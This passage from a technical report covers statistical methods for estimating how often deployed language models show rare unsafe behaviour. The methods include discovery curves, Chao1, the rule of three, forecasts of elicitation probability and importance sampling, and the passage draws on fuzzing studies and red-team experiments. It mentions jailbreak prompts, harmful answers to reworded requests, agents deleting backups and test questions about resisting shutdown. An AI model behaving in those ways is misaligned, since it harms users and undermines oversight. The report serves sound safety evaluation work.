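These users can quickly make a rare behaviour common. A behaviour that would occur once in a billion sessions of ordinary use probably does not appear in a log of 100 million sessions. Suppose one person then finds a prompt that triggers it reliably and publishes the prompt, and 50,000 people try it. The earlier estimate may have been accurate for the log, but it could not have predicted this, because the counts reflect only what people had tried by then. Fixing the behaviour may lead the same people to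 look for another.

The developer can at least estimate the rate for such users separately. Suppose 1,000 of the million reviewed sessions come from people who are clearly testing the model's limits, and 30 of the 60 singletons are among them. The estimated chance of seeing a new kind of unsafe behaviour is then 3% in each of these sessions and about 30 per million in the others. If the number of testing sessions tripled, the overall rate would rise from 60 to about 120 per million. The same calculation works for other changes in the mix of users, such as growth in agent use or in a new country. It assumes that the rate within each group stays the same, which is doubtful for people who are learning from one another.

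### Warning signs

The most useful check is a discovery curve, which plots the number of kinds of unsafe behaviour found so far against the number of sessions reviewed, in the order the sessions took place. Its slope is the rate at which reviewers find new kinds. If the probability of each kind stays fixed, that rate can only fall on average, because each discovery leaves one fewer kind to find. If the curve bends upward more than chance would explain, something has changed.

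In the invented example with 50 recent singletons, reviewers found at most 76 kinds in the first 800,000 sessions (95 per million) and at least 50 new kinds in the last 200,000 (250 per million). To judge whether chance could explain such a bend in the curve, the analyst can shuffle the order of the sessions many times and redraw the curve each time. Here, the last fifth of a shuffled sample would usually contain between 7 and 19 new kinds. If the sample consists of whole accounts, the analyst should shuffle accounts instead of sessions, so that repetition by individual users doesn't look like drift.

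An upward bend does not show that the model has got worse, because the reviewers may have begun to divide behaviours more finely, or the developer may have given the grader new instructions. The developer could settle whether the model or the grading changed by regrading older sessions with the current grader before those sessions expire.

The curve of kinds found against sessions reviewed can be nearly straight whether or not the model has changed. This happens when updates introduce new kinds of unsafe behaviour about as fast as reviewers find the old ones, and also when a stable model has a very large number of rare kinds.

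Another check is to use the first half of the review to predict how many new kinds of unsafe behaviour the second half will contain, then compare the prediction with the result. *Words and Echoes* (Baroni and Evert, 2007) similarly uses cross-validation to test models of word frequency, since words are not randomly spread through text either. Eriksson suggests this check after an experiment with messages on a social network, in which his estimators gave very different results depending on whether he shuffled the messages or kept them in their true order. An estimator that did well on the shuffled messages did not necessarily do well on the real sequence. A developer who tests an estimator only on random halves of a log could therefore be far too confident in its predictions for next month.

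## Tests of the estimators against known answers

Researchers have tested these estimators in settings other than AI safety, where they could find out at least roughly what the right answer was.

### Fuzzing as species discovery

Fuzzing finds software bugs by running a program on many automatically generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing as a survey of species. Each input is a specimen, and its species is the path it takes through the program's code. After n inputs, f_1/n estimates the chance that the next input takes a new path, and Chao1 gives a minimum for the number of paths not yet found.

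Böhme added the estimators to AFL, a widely used fuzzer, and ran it on six open-source programs ranging from 44,000 to 3.5 million lines of code. He ran it ten times on each program, for 100 hours each time. Nobody knows how many paths these programs have, so he used the number found after 100 hours as the answer, but warned that the true number could be much higher.

The table, calculated from his averages, compares the number of undiscovered paths that Chao1 implied after six hours with the number that the fuzzer found over the next 94 hours.

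| Program | Paths found in 6 hours | Further paths implied by Chao1 | Further paths found by 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| json | 2,612 | 34 | 53 |
| wireshark | 427 | 9 | 29 |
| libjpeg-turbo | 2,224 | 112 | 399 |
| openssl | 1,041 | 165 | 403 |
| libxml2 | 5,071 | 3,780 | 2,585 |
| ffmpeg | 2,420 | 950 | 148 |

For the first four programs, Chao1 was too low by a factor of 1.5 to 3.6. This is consistent with Chao1 being a minimum, but it shows how far below the true number a minimum can be. Böhme continued the libxml2 runs to 800 hours and found about 5,800 more paths in all, so Chao1 was too low there too. For ffmpeg, Chao1 was about six times too high, and the fuzzer found almost nothing new after 48 hours. Böhme attributes such early errors partly to the starting inputs, which vary in quality and which the fuzzer has not yet worked through.

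The reported errors are much smaller because they are percentages of all paths, including those already found. For four of the six programs, the estimated total came within 10% of the final count in the first 12 hours. For libjpeg-turbo, the six-hour estimate of the total was only 11% too low, but the estimate of the paths not yet found, the number a safety team would care about, was too low by a factor of 3.6.

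His short-range forecasts have the same weakness. From hour 18 on, forecasts of the total number of paths up to four hours ahead were within 2% of the actual total. But between hours 6 and 48, no program's total grew by more than about 3% every four hours on average, so a forecast of no new paths would have been nearly as accurate.

### When the fuzzer builds on its finds

AFL keeps any input that reaches new code and alters the kept inputs to create more. Rare paths therefore become more likely as a run goes on. This effect, which Böhme calls adaptive bias, breaks the assumption of fixed probabilities.

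A fuzzing run can look finished when it is not, because discoveries can tail off and then surge when the fuzzer finds by chance a "magic number", a particular value that the program requires before it continues. In one libjpeg-turbo run, the count jumped from about 2,000 paths to 2,500 after about 65 hours. Chao1 cannot predict such a jump, or the effect of a new jailbreak, because the earlier counts contain no sign of it.

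*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) introduces estimators that allow for adaptive bias. Another approach is to wait, since the bias fades as the fuzzer finds fewer new inputs to build on. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test a proposal that the estimates become reliable once f_1 has fallen to the level of f_2. The researchers will run fuzzers with and without feedback from earlier finds and check whether the two estimates agree at that point. They have not published any results.

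If all kinds are equally common, f_1 equals f_2 when each kind has appeared twice on average, and Chao1 is accurate at that point. Under a power law, f_1 is always more than twice f_2, so the two never become equal. In the invented safety data, f_1 is three times f_2, so a developer who waited for them to be equal before trusting Chao1 would not yet trust its estimate.

### Many discoveries from one input

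A single input usually runs many pieces of code. If we count pieces of code instead of paths, the first input to enter a rarely used part of a program can create hundreds of singletons at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an imaginary example in which the 100th input raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021. The estimate f_1/n then jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

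The remedy, already described for sessions that show several kinds of behaviour, is to count the inputs that contain at least one singleton. In the example, that number rises only from two to three, and the estimated chance of reaching new code from 0.02 to 0.03. On eight real programs, the median error of this method was a fifth of the error of f_1/n. Testers who stop when the estimated chance of new code falls below a chosen level would waste about seven times as much time with f_1/n as with this method.

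The two methods should give similar answers for ordinary chat sessions. They could differ greatly for long agent runs, where one early mistake may lead to a dozen kinds of unsafe behaviour that rarely occur otherwise.

### A reliability check that needs no answer

Researchers have no precise and efficient way to work out how much of a real program a fuzzer could reach. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachable Coverage* that such a method would solve the general problem of verifying software.

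In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to test twelve estimators, including several versions of Chao's. One is to generate 100 artificial programs, averaging 100,000 lines, so that the reachable code in each is known. They plan to fuzz each program 100 times, for at least 24 hours each time, and compare the estimates with the true amount of reachable code.

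The other test uses 32 real programs and requires no known answer. The estimators count the time intervals in which each piece of code was reached, and earlier work used 15-minute intervals. The amount of reachable code does not depend on the interval length, so intervals of five or 60 minutes should give much the same estimate. If they do not, something is wrong with the estimator or its assumptions.

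The paper is a registered report, which sets out a study's methods before the results are known, so it does not yet show which of the twelve estimators are reliable. It cites a study by Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), who used such estimators to predict how many deliberately inserted faults software tests could detect, and found the estimates unreliable when the sampling unit changed.

A developer could run the same check on reviewed sessions by counting kinds per session, per user and per day. In the earlier example of 500 users, Chao1 gave a minimum of one unseen kind when counting sessions and about 12 when counting users, so the estimate would fail the check. Passing would be weaker evidence than failing, because models C and D would both pass with a minimum of 90 unseen kinds if their sessions were independent, although C has about 150 and D about 30,000.

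### How many theorems a model can name

To count theorems, Li and colleagues asked each of nine models 30,000 times for a list of 20 theorems, which gave up to 600,000 answers per model. They discarded any answer they could not match to an entry in Wikipedia, MathSciNet or ProofWiki, and counted answers that matched the same web page as one theorem.

In a validation test, the estimator used a random half, third or quarter of the responses to predict how many further theorems the rest would contain. Across 100 random shuffles, the predictions on average closely matched the true numbers for every model.

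That is encouraging for t = 1, 2 and 3, but the paper's main estimates use t = 100, or about 60 million further answers, which nobody has collected. Li and colleagues chose 100 because the estimates hardly rose after about t = 80. But estimates that use Efron and Thisted's weights, as the paper's do, level off whatever the data, as they did for the invented safety log. The same method implausibly predicted that one model, Qwen2.5-7B, would name no new diseases in 15 million more answers after naming 763 in 150,000.

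Random splits also make the test easier than it looks. When half the responses are hidden at random, the Good–Toulmin formula is right on average for any data, because each theorem adds the same amount, on average, to the prediction and to the true number of new theorems. A theorem that appears once is equally likely to fall in the visible half, where it adds one to the prediction, or in the hidden half, where it adds one to the true number. If a theorem appears twice, there is a 25% chance that both appearances are hidden, which adds one to the true number. There is a 50% chance that they are divided, which adds one to the prediction, and a 25% chance that both are visible, which subtracts one from the prediction. The theorem therefore adds an average of 0.25 to both the prediction and the true number. The two averages are also equal for any other number of appearances.

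A random split can still show how much individual predictions vary and whether the weights introduce a bias, but not whether future data will resemble past data. Gale and Sampson found close agreement between two random halves of a body of news text, and their result has the same limitation.

For theorems this matters less, because every query used the same model and prompt. The totals still depended on how the researchers asked and what they counted. Clearer instructions and longer lists produced more theorems, and counting laws, lemmas and other named results as well raised the estimate for GPT-4o from 1,189 to 2,410. A deployed model receives millions of different prompts, and no encyclopedia exists to match its unsafe behaviours against.

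### Searching the web for suppliers

Qi, Qi and Wagh (2026), in *Coverage-Aware Web Crawling*, used Chao1 to judge how complete a web search was. Their program read 144 pages in five rounds, looking for companies that make equipment for semiconductor factories. A language model extracted 664 items from those pages, of which 587 appeared once and 51 twice. Chao1 therefore implies at least 587²/(2 × 51), or about 3,380, undiscovered items, so the search had found at most 16.4% of the total.

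The researchers checked Chao1's estimate of the search's coverage against a list of 195 known companies. The program had found 19 of them, or 9.7%, and the researchers concluded that Chao1 had overstated the coverage. An error in this direction is expected, because Chao1 estimates a minimum for the total, which gives a maximum for the share found.

But the two percentages measure different things. Only 127 of the 664 items are companies; the rest are 316 products, 144 industry sectors and 77 places. Between the second and fifth rounds, the number of items rose from 420 to 664 while the number of listed companies found did not change. A fair test would apply Chao1 to companies alone and compare the result with a complete list of them. The researchers acknowledge that their list may leave out small firms.

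Other figures in the study suggest that its estimate of 4,042 items is very uncertain. The estimate's 95% interval runs from 469 to 1,035, which does not contain the estimate itself, and a growth curve fitted to the same discoveries levels off at 1,136. The program also chose later pages to fill gaps in what it had found, so its discoveries were not a random sample.

A developer could easily make the same mistake when checking a review against a list of failures from pre-release testing. If testers recorded broad failure types and reviewers recorded narrow ones, the share of the testers' list that reviewers found would be a poor guide to the share of narrow kinds they had missed.

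### Predicting new words in unseen text

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Forking*, provide a more direct test of the missing mass, as part of a study of why some language models suddenly get worse at predicting new text when they train repeatedly on the same data. To find out how often a familiar phrase would continue in an unfamiliar way, they recorded which token followed each run of two or three tokens (words or parts of words) in 50 million tokens of training text. They counted a continuation as new if it had never followed that phrase in training.

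The estimator uses phrases seen twice in training to estimate how often a phrase seen once will have a new continuation the next time it appears. If one of the two appearances is left out, its continuation looks new whenever it differs from the other one. This happened for 69.9% of two-token phrases, which is the estimated chance of a new continuation. The true figure in a separate text of 49 million tokens was 79.0%. For three-token phrases, the estimate was 66.9% and the true figure was 78.0%.

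The test was repeated for phrases seen up to 1,000 times. The estimates closely followed the decline in new continuations as phrases became more familiar, but were always too low. They were 87% to 88.5% of the true values for two-token phrases and 86% to 94% for three-token phrases.

A difference between the two texts could explain some of the shortfall, but the researchers found a similar shortfall when they split the training text in two. They note that real text does not consist of independent draws. A likely cause is that a phrase that recurs in a document tends to continue in the same way, which makes new continuations look rarer than they are. Repeated behaviour by one user likewise makes new behaviour look rarer than it is among new users.

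### The direction and size of the errors

| Test | What it estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Böhme, Chao1 after six hours | Paths still to be found | Too low by a factor of 1.5 to 3.6 for five programs, six times too high for one |
| Lee and Böhme, f_1/n | Chance that the next input reaches new code | Too high, with five times the median error of counting inputs |
| Li and colleagues, Efron–Thisted weights | Further theorems | Close at t = 1 to 3, untested at t = 100 |
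| Qi and colleagues, Chao1 | Share of items found | 16.4% against 9.7%, but for different populations |
| Yu and colleagues, Good–Turing | Chance of a new continuation | 6% to 14% too low |

(The first row uses the 800-hour count for libxml2.)

Inputs that revealed many new pieces of code at once made f_1/n too high as an estimate of the missing mass, while repetition within documents probably made the estimate too low. For a safety log, the remedies are to count sessions that contain a singleton and to leave out whole users or weeks, as described earlier.

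An error of the size that Yu and colleagues found would raise the missing mass in the invented data from 60 per million to between 64 and 70, well inside the 95% interval of 40 to 80. An error like the one for libjpeg-turbo would raise the number of unseen kinds from 90 to about 320. The fuzzing forecasts also covered only about 16 times the original sample, while a forecast from a 1% review has to cover 99 times its sample.

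### A hold-out test for a safety log

The obvious way for a safety team to test an estimator is to hide part of a labelled log, predict what it contains from the rest, and check the prediction against the hidden part. Nobody seems to have published such a test for unsafe behaviour.

Suppose the developer hides a random 900,000 of the million reviewed sessions in the invented data. The 100,000 visible sessions would contain about 33 kinds of unsafe behaviour on average, with 22 seen once and four seen twice. From those averages, the methods predict the following numbers of new kinds in the hidden sessions.

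| Method | New kinds in the hidden sessions |
|---|---|
| Lower limit, by the reasoning behind Chao1 | 57 |
| Power law, α = f_1/S | 119 |
| Ceiling from the missing mass | 199 |
| True number | 93 |

The limits hold here, and the power law is 28% too high. Real data could give quite different scores.

Predicting the second half of the review from the first is a harder test, as is hiding all the sessions of some customers. With about 47 kinds seen once and 15 seen twice in the first half, roughly 30 to 64 sessions in the second half should show a new kind. If 95 do, the model, its users or the grading has probably changed. Running the random version of the test as well would show how much of an error is due to chance.

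Reviewers should label all the sessions in a random order before anyone divides them into visible and hidden parts. If they label the visible part first, they may force unfamiliar behaviour in the hidden part into categories they already know. The analyst should also fix the method and its settings in advance. Li and colleagues used the hidden responses to choose the setting k, so those responses were no longer an independent test of it.

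Each forecast needs a simple baseline for comparison, such as the assumption that new kinds will keep appearing at their most recent rate. It also needs a 95% interval, so that the developer can check whether such intervals contain the true number about 95% of the time. One log is not enough for this check, because repeated shuffles reuse the same sessions. A developer could instead run one test for each model release and collect the results.

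A hold-out test cannot check predictions about kinds too rare to appear in the reviewed sessions. To imitate a 1% review, the developer would have to hide 990,000 of the million reviewed sessions and predict from the remaining 10,000, which would include about 20 unsafe sessions and five singletons. Success would suggest that the method can extrapolate from kinds that occur once in 10,000 sessions to kinds that occur once in a million, but the forecast for the full log has to extrapolate to kinds that occur once in 100 million.

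A developer could plant artificial behaviours in a copy of the log at chosen rates. This would provide a known answer at any rarity, much as the artificial programs do for fuzzing, and would be a good test of whether reviewers recognise and sort rare behaviours correctly. But the estimator's score would depend on the chosen rates, and nobody knows which rates are realistic for unseen behaviours.

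## Estimating how often a named behaviour occurs

Good–Turing methods deal with kinds of behaviour that nobody has seen. Once somebody has named a kind, such as an agent deleting a customer's backups, measuring how often it occurs is a different and easier problem, because the developer can describe the behaviour to a grader, search old sessions for it and write prompts that might provoke it.

### The rule of three

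If reviewers find five cases of backup deletion in a million randomly chosen sessions, the estimated rate is five per million, with a 95% interval from about 1.6 to 11.7. If they find none, they can still set an upper limit. The chance that n sessions all miss a behaviour with probability p, about e^(−np), falls to 5% when np is 3. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that p is below

3/n

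If reviewers find no case in a million sessions, the upper limit on the rate is 3 per million, or about 300 of the 99 million unreviewed sessions. Lowering the limit to one in 100 million would require reviewing 300 million sessions without finding a case, which is three times as many as the whole log contains.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have performed a procedure on more than 30 patients without a disastrous complication.

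*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The same question applies to a grader that finds no cases of a behaviour. If the grader catches only half the cases, the limit doubles to 6/n, and if it cannot recognise the behaviour, finding no cases sets no limit on the rate.

The developer also has to name the behaviour before the review. The kinds that never appeared in the invented sample of a million sessions have a combined probability of about 60 per million, which is 20 times the limit from the rule of three. The rule does not apply to them as a group because the sample determines which kinds belong to the group.

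If a developer names 1,000 behaviours and each has a true rate of 3 per million, about 50 of them will be absent from a sample of one million sessions by chance. To be 95% confident that every absent behaviour on the list is below the limit, the developer has to raise the limit to about 9.9/n.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that these upper limits can give misleading results when used in further calculations. Suppose none of the 1,000 named behaviours appeared. Adding up their separate limits of 3 per million gives 3,000 per million, more than the 2,000 sessions per million that showed anything unsafe. The developer should instead treat "any behaviour on the list" as one behaviour, which gives a limit of 3 per million for the whole list.

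The limit can also be far above the true rate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators tell drug companies to use the rule for side effects that turn up only after a drug goes on sale, which can make some of them look more common than they are. A side effect absent from a trial of 3,000 patients gets a limit of one in 1,000, even if it affects one patient in a million. *The Role of Informative Priors* recommends combining the data with whatever else is known. An AI developer could use, for example, the rate of the same behaviour in an earlier model.

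### Forecasting from near misses

A session that shows nothing unsafe may still have had a chance of going wrong, because language models choose their words partly at random. The same prompt can produce 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a query produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. A developer can measure this probability even for queries that have so far caused no harm, and it provides much more information than a record of whether each session showed the behaviour.

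The method starts with a set of test queries and the elicitation probability p of each. Each p is converted into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. The analyst takes the ten highest scores, finds the share of queries that score at least as high as each one, and fits a straight line relating the scores to the logarithms of those shares. Extending the line gives a forecast for larger sets of queries. For example, the score that the line predicts one query in 100,000 will reach gives an estimate of the highest p among 100,000 queries.

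Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the tenth riskiest has an elicitation probability of 10^(−6) and the riskiest has one of 10^(−4). The exponent shrinks by a third between the top 1% of queries and the top 0.1%. If the line is straight, it shrinks by another third each time the share falls by a further factor of ten. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then have a probability of about 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%.

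Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. The largest values in big samples tend to follow one of three distributions, and one of these, the Gumbel, produces such a line. Jones and colleagues chose it partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, but they do not prove that elicitation probabilities must follow it.

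For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to extract information about that substance. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they report that 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

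Across all the sample sizes and four models, 72% of forecasts were off by at most one power of ten. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. For the average to be that high, the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. The main method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

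Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence, which can be calculated directly from the model without generating any answers, and did not count other harmful answers. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues generated 100 to 500 real answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The forecast predicted 75% of the cases in which no test query succeeded more than half the time but a later query did.

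They also tried the method on 107 multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as resisting a shutdown, varying the system prompt instead of the user's query. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose the misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. However, a model's choice between two written options may not reflect what it would do as an agent.

In a log, the number of unsafe sessions may matter more than the worst query. If one query in 90,000 has a 1% chance of producing a behaviour and the others have none, the behaviour occurs once in nine million sessions. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour. With 1,000 test queries, those forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

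All the test and later queries came from the same source, so Jones and colleagues did not examine what happens when users change their prompts, which attackers do constantly. The fit also uses only ten queries, so one unusual query can tilt the line. They suggest applying the method to live traffic, where a developer could track the highest elicitation probability so far and see that a named behaviour was becoming likely before it occurred. Regular updates would also reduce the problem of use changing over time.

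### Two different straight lines

This line has little in common with the one in Simple Good–Turing, although both involve logarithms and least squares. Each point in Simple Good–Turing shows how many kinds of behaviour appeared a given number of times, whereas each point in Jones and colleagues' plot is a single query, and the whole plot concerns one behaviour. The slope of their line shows how quickly the worst query gets worse as the number of queries grows. It cannot be converted into the tail index α, and a good fit is not evidence that the number of kinds follows a power law.

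The forecast from 900 queries to 90,000 covers 100 times the original sample, almost exactly the ratio at which the Good–Toulmin formula gave absurd answers for the invented log. Jones and colleagues can forecast that far because they assume a shape for the tail and can measure how close each query came to causing the behaviour. Nobody can measure that for a behaviour that hasn't been named.

### Estimating the chance of a rare output

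Measuring an elicitation probability directly takes many responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful response. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74.0% got at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

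These percentages are sensitive to mistakes by the model that judged the answers. If it wrongly marked one answer in 10,000 as harmful, a perfectly safe model would appear to give a harmful answer to about 63% of requests. The much lower figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests the judge was more accurate than this, at least on that model's answers.

Importance sampling reduces the number of responses needed. The researcher makes an altered copy of the model in which harmful answers are common and takes samples from the copy. To correct for the alteration, the researcher weights each harmful answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the copy. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples.

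For example, suppose there is only one harmful answer, which the original model gives one time in 10,000 and the copy gives one time in two. Its weight is 0.0002. Among 500 samples from the copy, about 250 are harmful, so the weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives about one in 10,000. The original model would probably produce no harmful answers in 500 attempts.

Angell and colleagues made their copies by adjusting the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse. A stronger adjustment produces more harmful answers, but the original model might hardly ever give those answers, which makes the weights erratic. The researchers therefore mixed the copy with the original, or switched back to the original after the first part of an answer, and used a tenth of the requests to find the best settings.

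The method's estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in answers to innocent questions, and it saved the most samples where the behaviour was rare. But the comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained nothing harmful, so it cannot confirm the method's smallest estimates, some below one in a billion.

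Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording. Picking the highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect, but ordinary sampling showed that most of it was real. With 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 11% of the original requests in a test set and to 61% of their worst rewordings.

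An estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to similar prompts. However, when the researchers randomly split the reworded requests, estimates from 30% of them did predict the risk from the other 70%. That test was fairly easy because almost every original request would have had rewordings in both parts. It does not show how well the method would predict the risk from a new type of request.

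The method requires access to the model's internals, which developers have but most outside researchers do not. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering. Long agent runs will probably be harder because small differences between the copy and the original multiply with every word, making the weights more variable.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

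The altered copy needs to produce the behaviour often, but examples for building such a copy can be hard to find. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid the need for examples by training the copy towards the event. The researcher supplies an exact test for whether the event happened and a training signal that gives partial credit for getting closer. A penalty keeps the copy from moving too far from the original model, and the method adjusts the penalty's strength during training.

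They tested it on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, mostly by estimating the probability that a particular word or part of a word would appear in the next 10 to 50 tokens. These events have little to do with safety, but their probabilities can be calculated accurately by independent means, down to one in a billion. For 50-token texts and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to be within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Even counting the training of the copy, the method used less than 1/800 as much computing.

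The gains were smaller for more complex events. The method reduced computing by at most 35-fold when three words had to appear in a given order, and by at most 11-fold when they could appear in any order. For an event with a probability of about 0.3%, the method used almost 60 times as much computing as ordinary sampling, because training the copy took far more computing than sampling until the event occurred.

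Importance sampling can also be badly wrong without any visible sign of error. Suppose an agent deletes backups with a typed command once in a million runs and through a script nine times in a million, but the training signal rewards only the command. The copy will use the command often and the script hardly ever. Most estimates will then be close to one in a million, ten times too low, and the weights will look steady. The method is still correct on average, because the copy very occasionally uses the script and produces an enormous estimate, but someone with only one estimate will probably have one that is too low. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that steady weights cannot prove that the copy has covered every route to an event, and they have not yet tested the method on realistic failures.

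### What the developer must specify first

| Method | Question it answers | What the developer must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing estimate | How likely is the next session to show a kind absent from the sample? | What counts as unsafe, and when two sessions show the same kind |
| Rule of three | How common could a behaviour be if reviewers found no cases? | The behaviour, before the review |
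| Forecasts by Jones and colleagues | How risky will the worst query be in a larger set? | The behaviour and a source of typical queries |
| Importance sampling by Angell and colleagues | How likely is a given prompt to produce a behaviour? | The prompt, the behaviour, and examples for building an altered model |
| Iterative unalignment by Yang and colleagues | The same, for much rarer outputs | The prompt, an exact test for the event, and a training signal |

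Only the Good–Turing estimate covers unnamed behaviours. The other methods can still improve a count of kinds, because a kind has a name once a review has found it, and these methods can then estimate how often it occurs.

### Searching for the singletons

Chao1's minimum of 90 unseen kinds is the missing mass divided by the average probability of a singleton. The estimate of that average, 0.67 per million, is uncertain because it is based on only 20 kinds seen twice. The developer could measure the average more directly by giving a grader descriptions of the 60 singletons and having it search ten million unreviewed sessions for them.

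Suppose the search finds 240 cases, an average of four per kind. The average probability is then 0.4 per million instead of 0.67, which raises the minimum number of unseen kinds from 90 to 150. This is still a minimum, and the missing mass of 60 per million is as uncertain as before, but the result no longer depends on the number of kinds seen twice.

The grader would have to be very accurate. One false alarm per million sessions for each kind would add ten false cases to the four genuine ones. People would need to reread everything the grader flagged, about 840 sessions in this example.

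### Replaying logged prompts

A developer can also run logged prompts through the model again and look for new kinds of behaviour in the responses. OpenAI's deployment simulation does this once per prompt with a new model. Running each prompt many times shows what else the model might have done, but it adds no new users or situations.

Two behaviours can each occur once in ten million sessions for different reasons. The first has a one-in-ten-million chance of occurring in response to any prompt. The second occurs every time the model runs in an unusual software set-up, which appears in one session in ten million. A review of a million sessions would probably miss both, but each would occur in about ten of the 99 million unreviewed sessions. If the developer replays the million reviewed prompts 99 times each, the first behaviour should also occur about ten times, but the second will not occur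 unless its set-up was already in the sample.

Reviewing new sessions is better than replaying old ones when both are available. For the same number of graded responses, a random selection of new sessions is at least as likely to reveal any given kind of unsafe behaviour, because replaying a prompt that cannot produce the behaviour reveals nothing, however many times it is replayed. Replaying makes more sense before a model's release, when no real sessions exist, or when privacy rules limit the developer to a small number of conversations.

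The developer can use the singletons to judge whether replaying is likely to help. It could rerun each of the 60 sessions 1,000 times and count how often the same behaviour returns. If the behaviour usually returns in hundreds of the replays, it is rare mainly because the situation is rare, and finding more kinds will require new sessions. If it seldom returns, much of its rarity comes from chance in the model's responses, and replaying other prompts could reveal many more kinds.

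Replays of the same prompt are not independent sessions, so the analyst should leave out one prompt at a time, with all its responses. Suppose each of the million prompts has ten responses, and 200 prompts each produce a kind of behaviour that no other prompt does. For 150 of these, the kind appears in one of the ten responses, and for the other 50 it appears in five. The chance that a response to a new prompt shows a kind not seen in any of these responses is then (150 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.5) in a million, or 40 per million. Treating the ten million responses as separate sessions would give 150 in ten million, or 15 per million, which is much too low.

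In this example, collecting ten times as many responses reduced the missing mass only from 60 to 40 per million. Rewording the prompts might reveal more kinds, since wording mattered so much in the tests by Angell and colleagues. But nobody knows how often users would send the reworded prompts, so the responses to them can add to the list of known kinds but not to the count of sessions.
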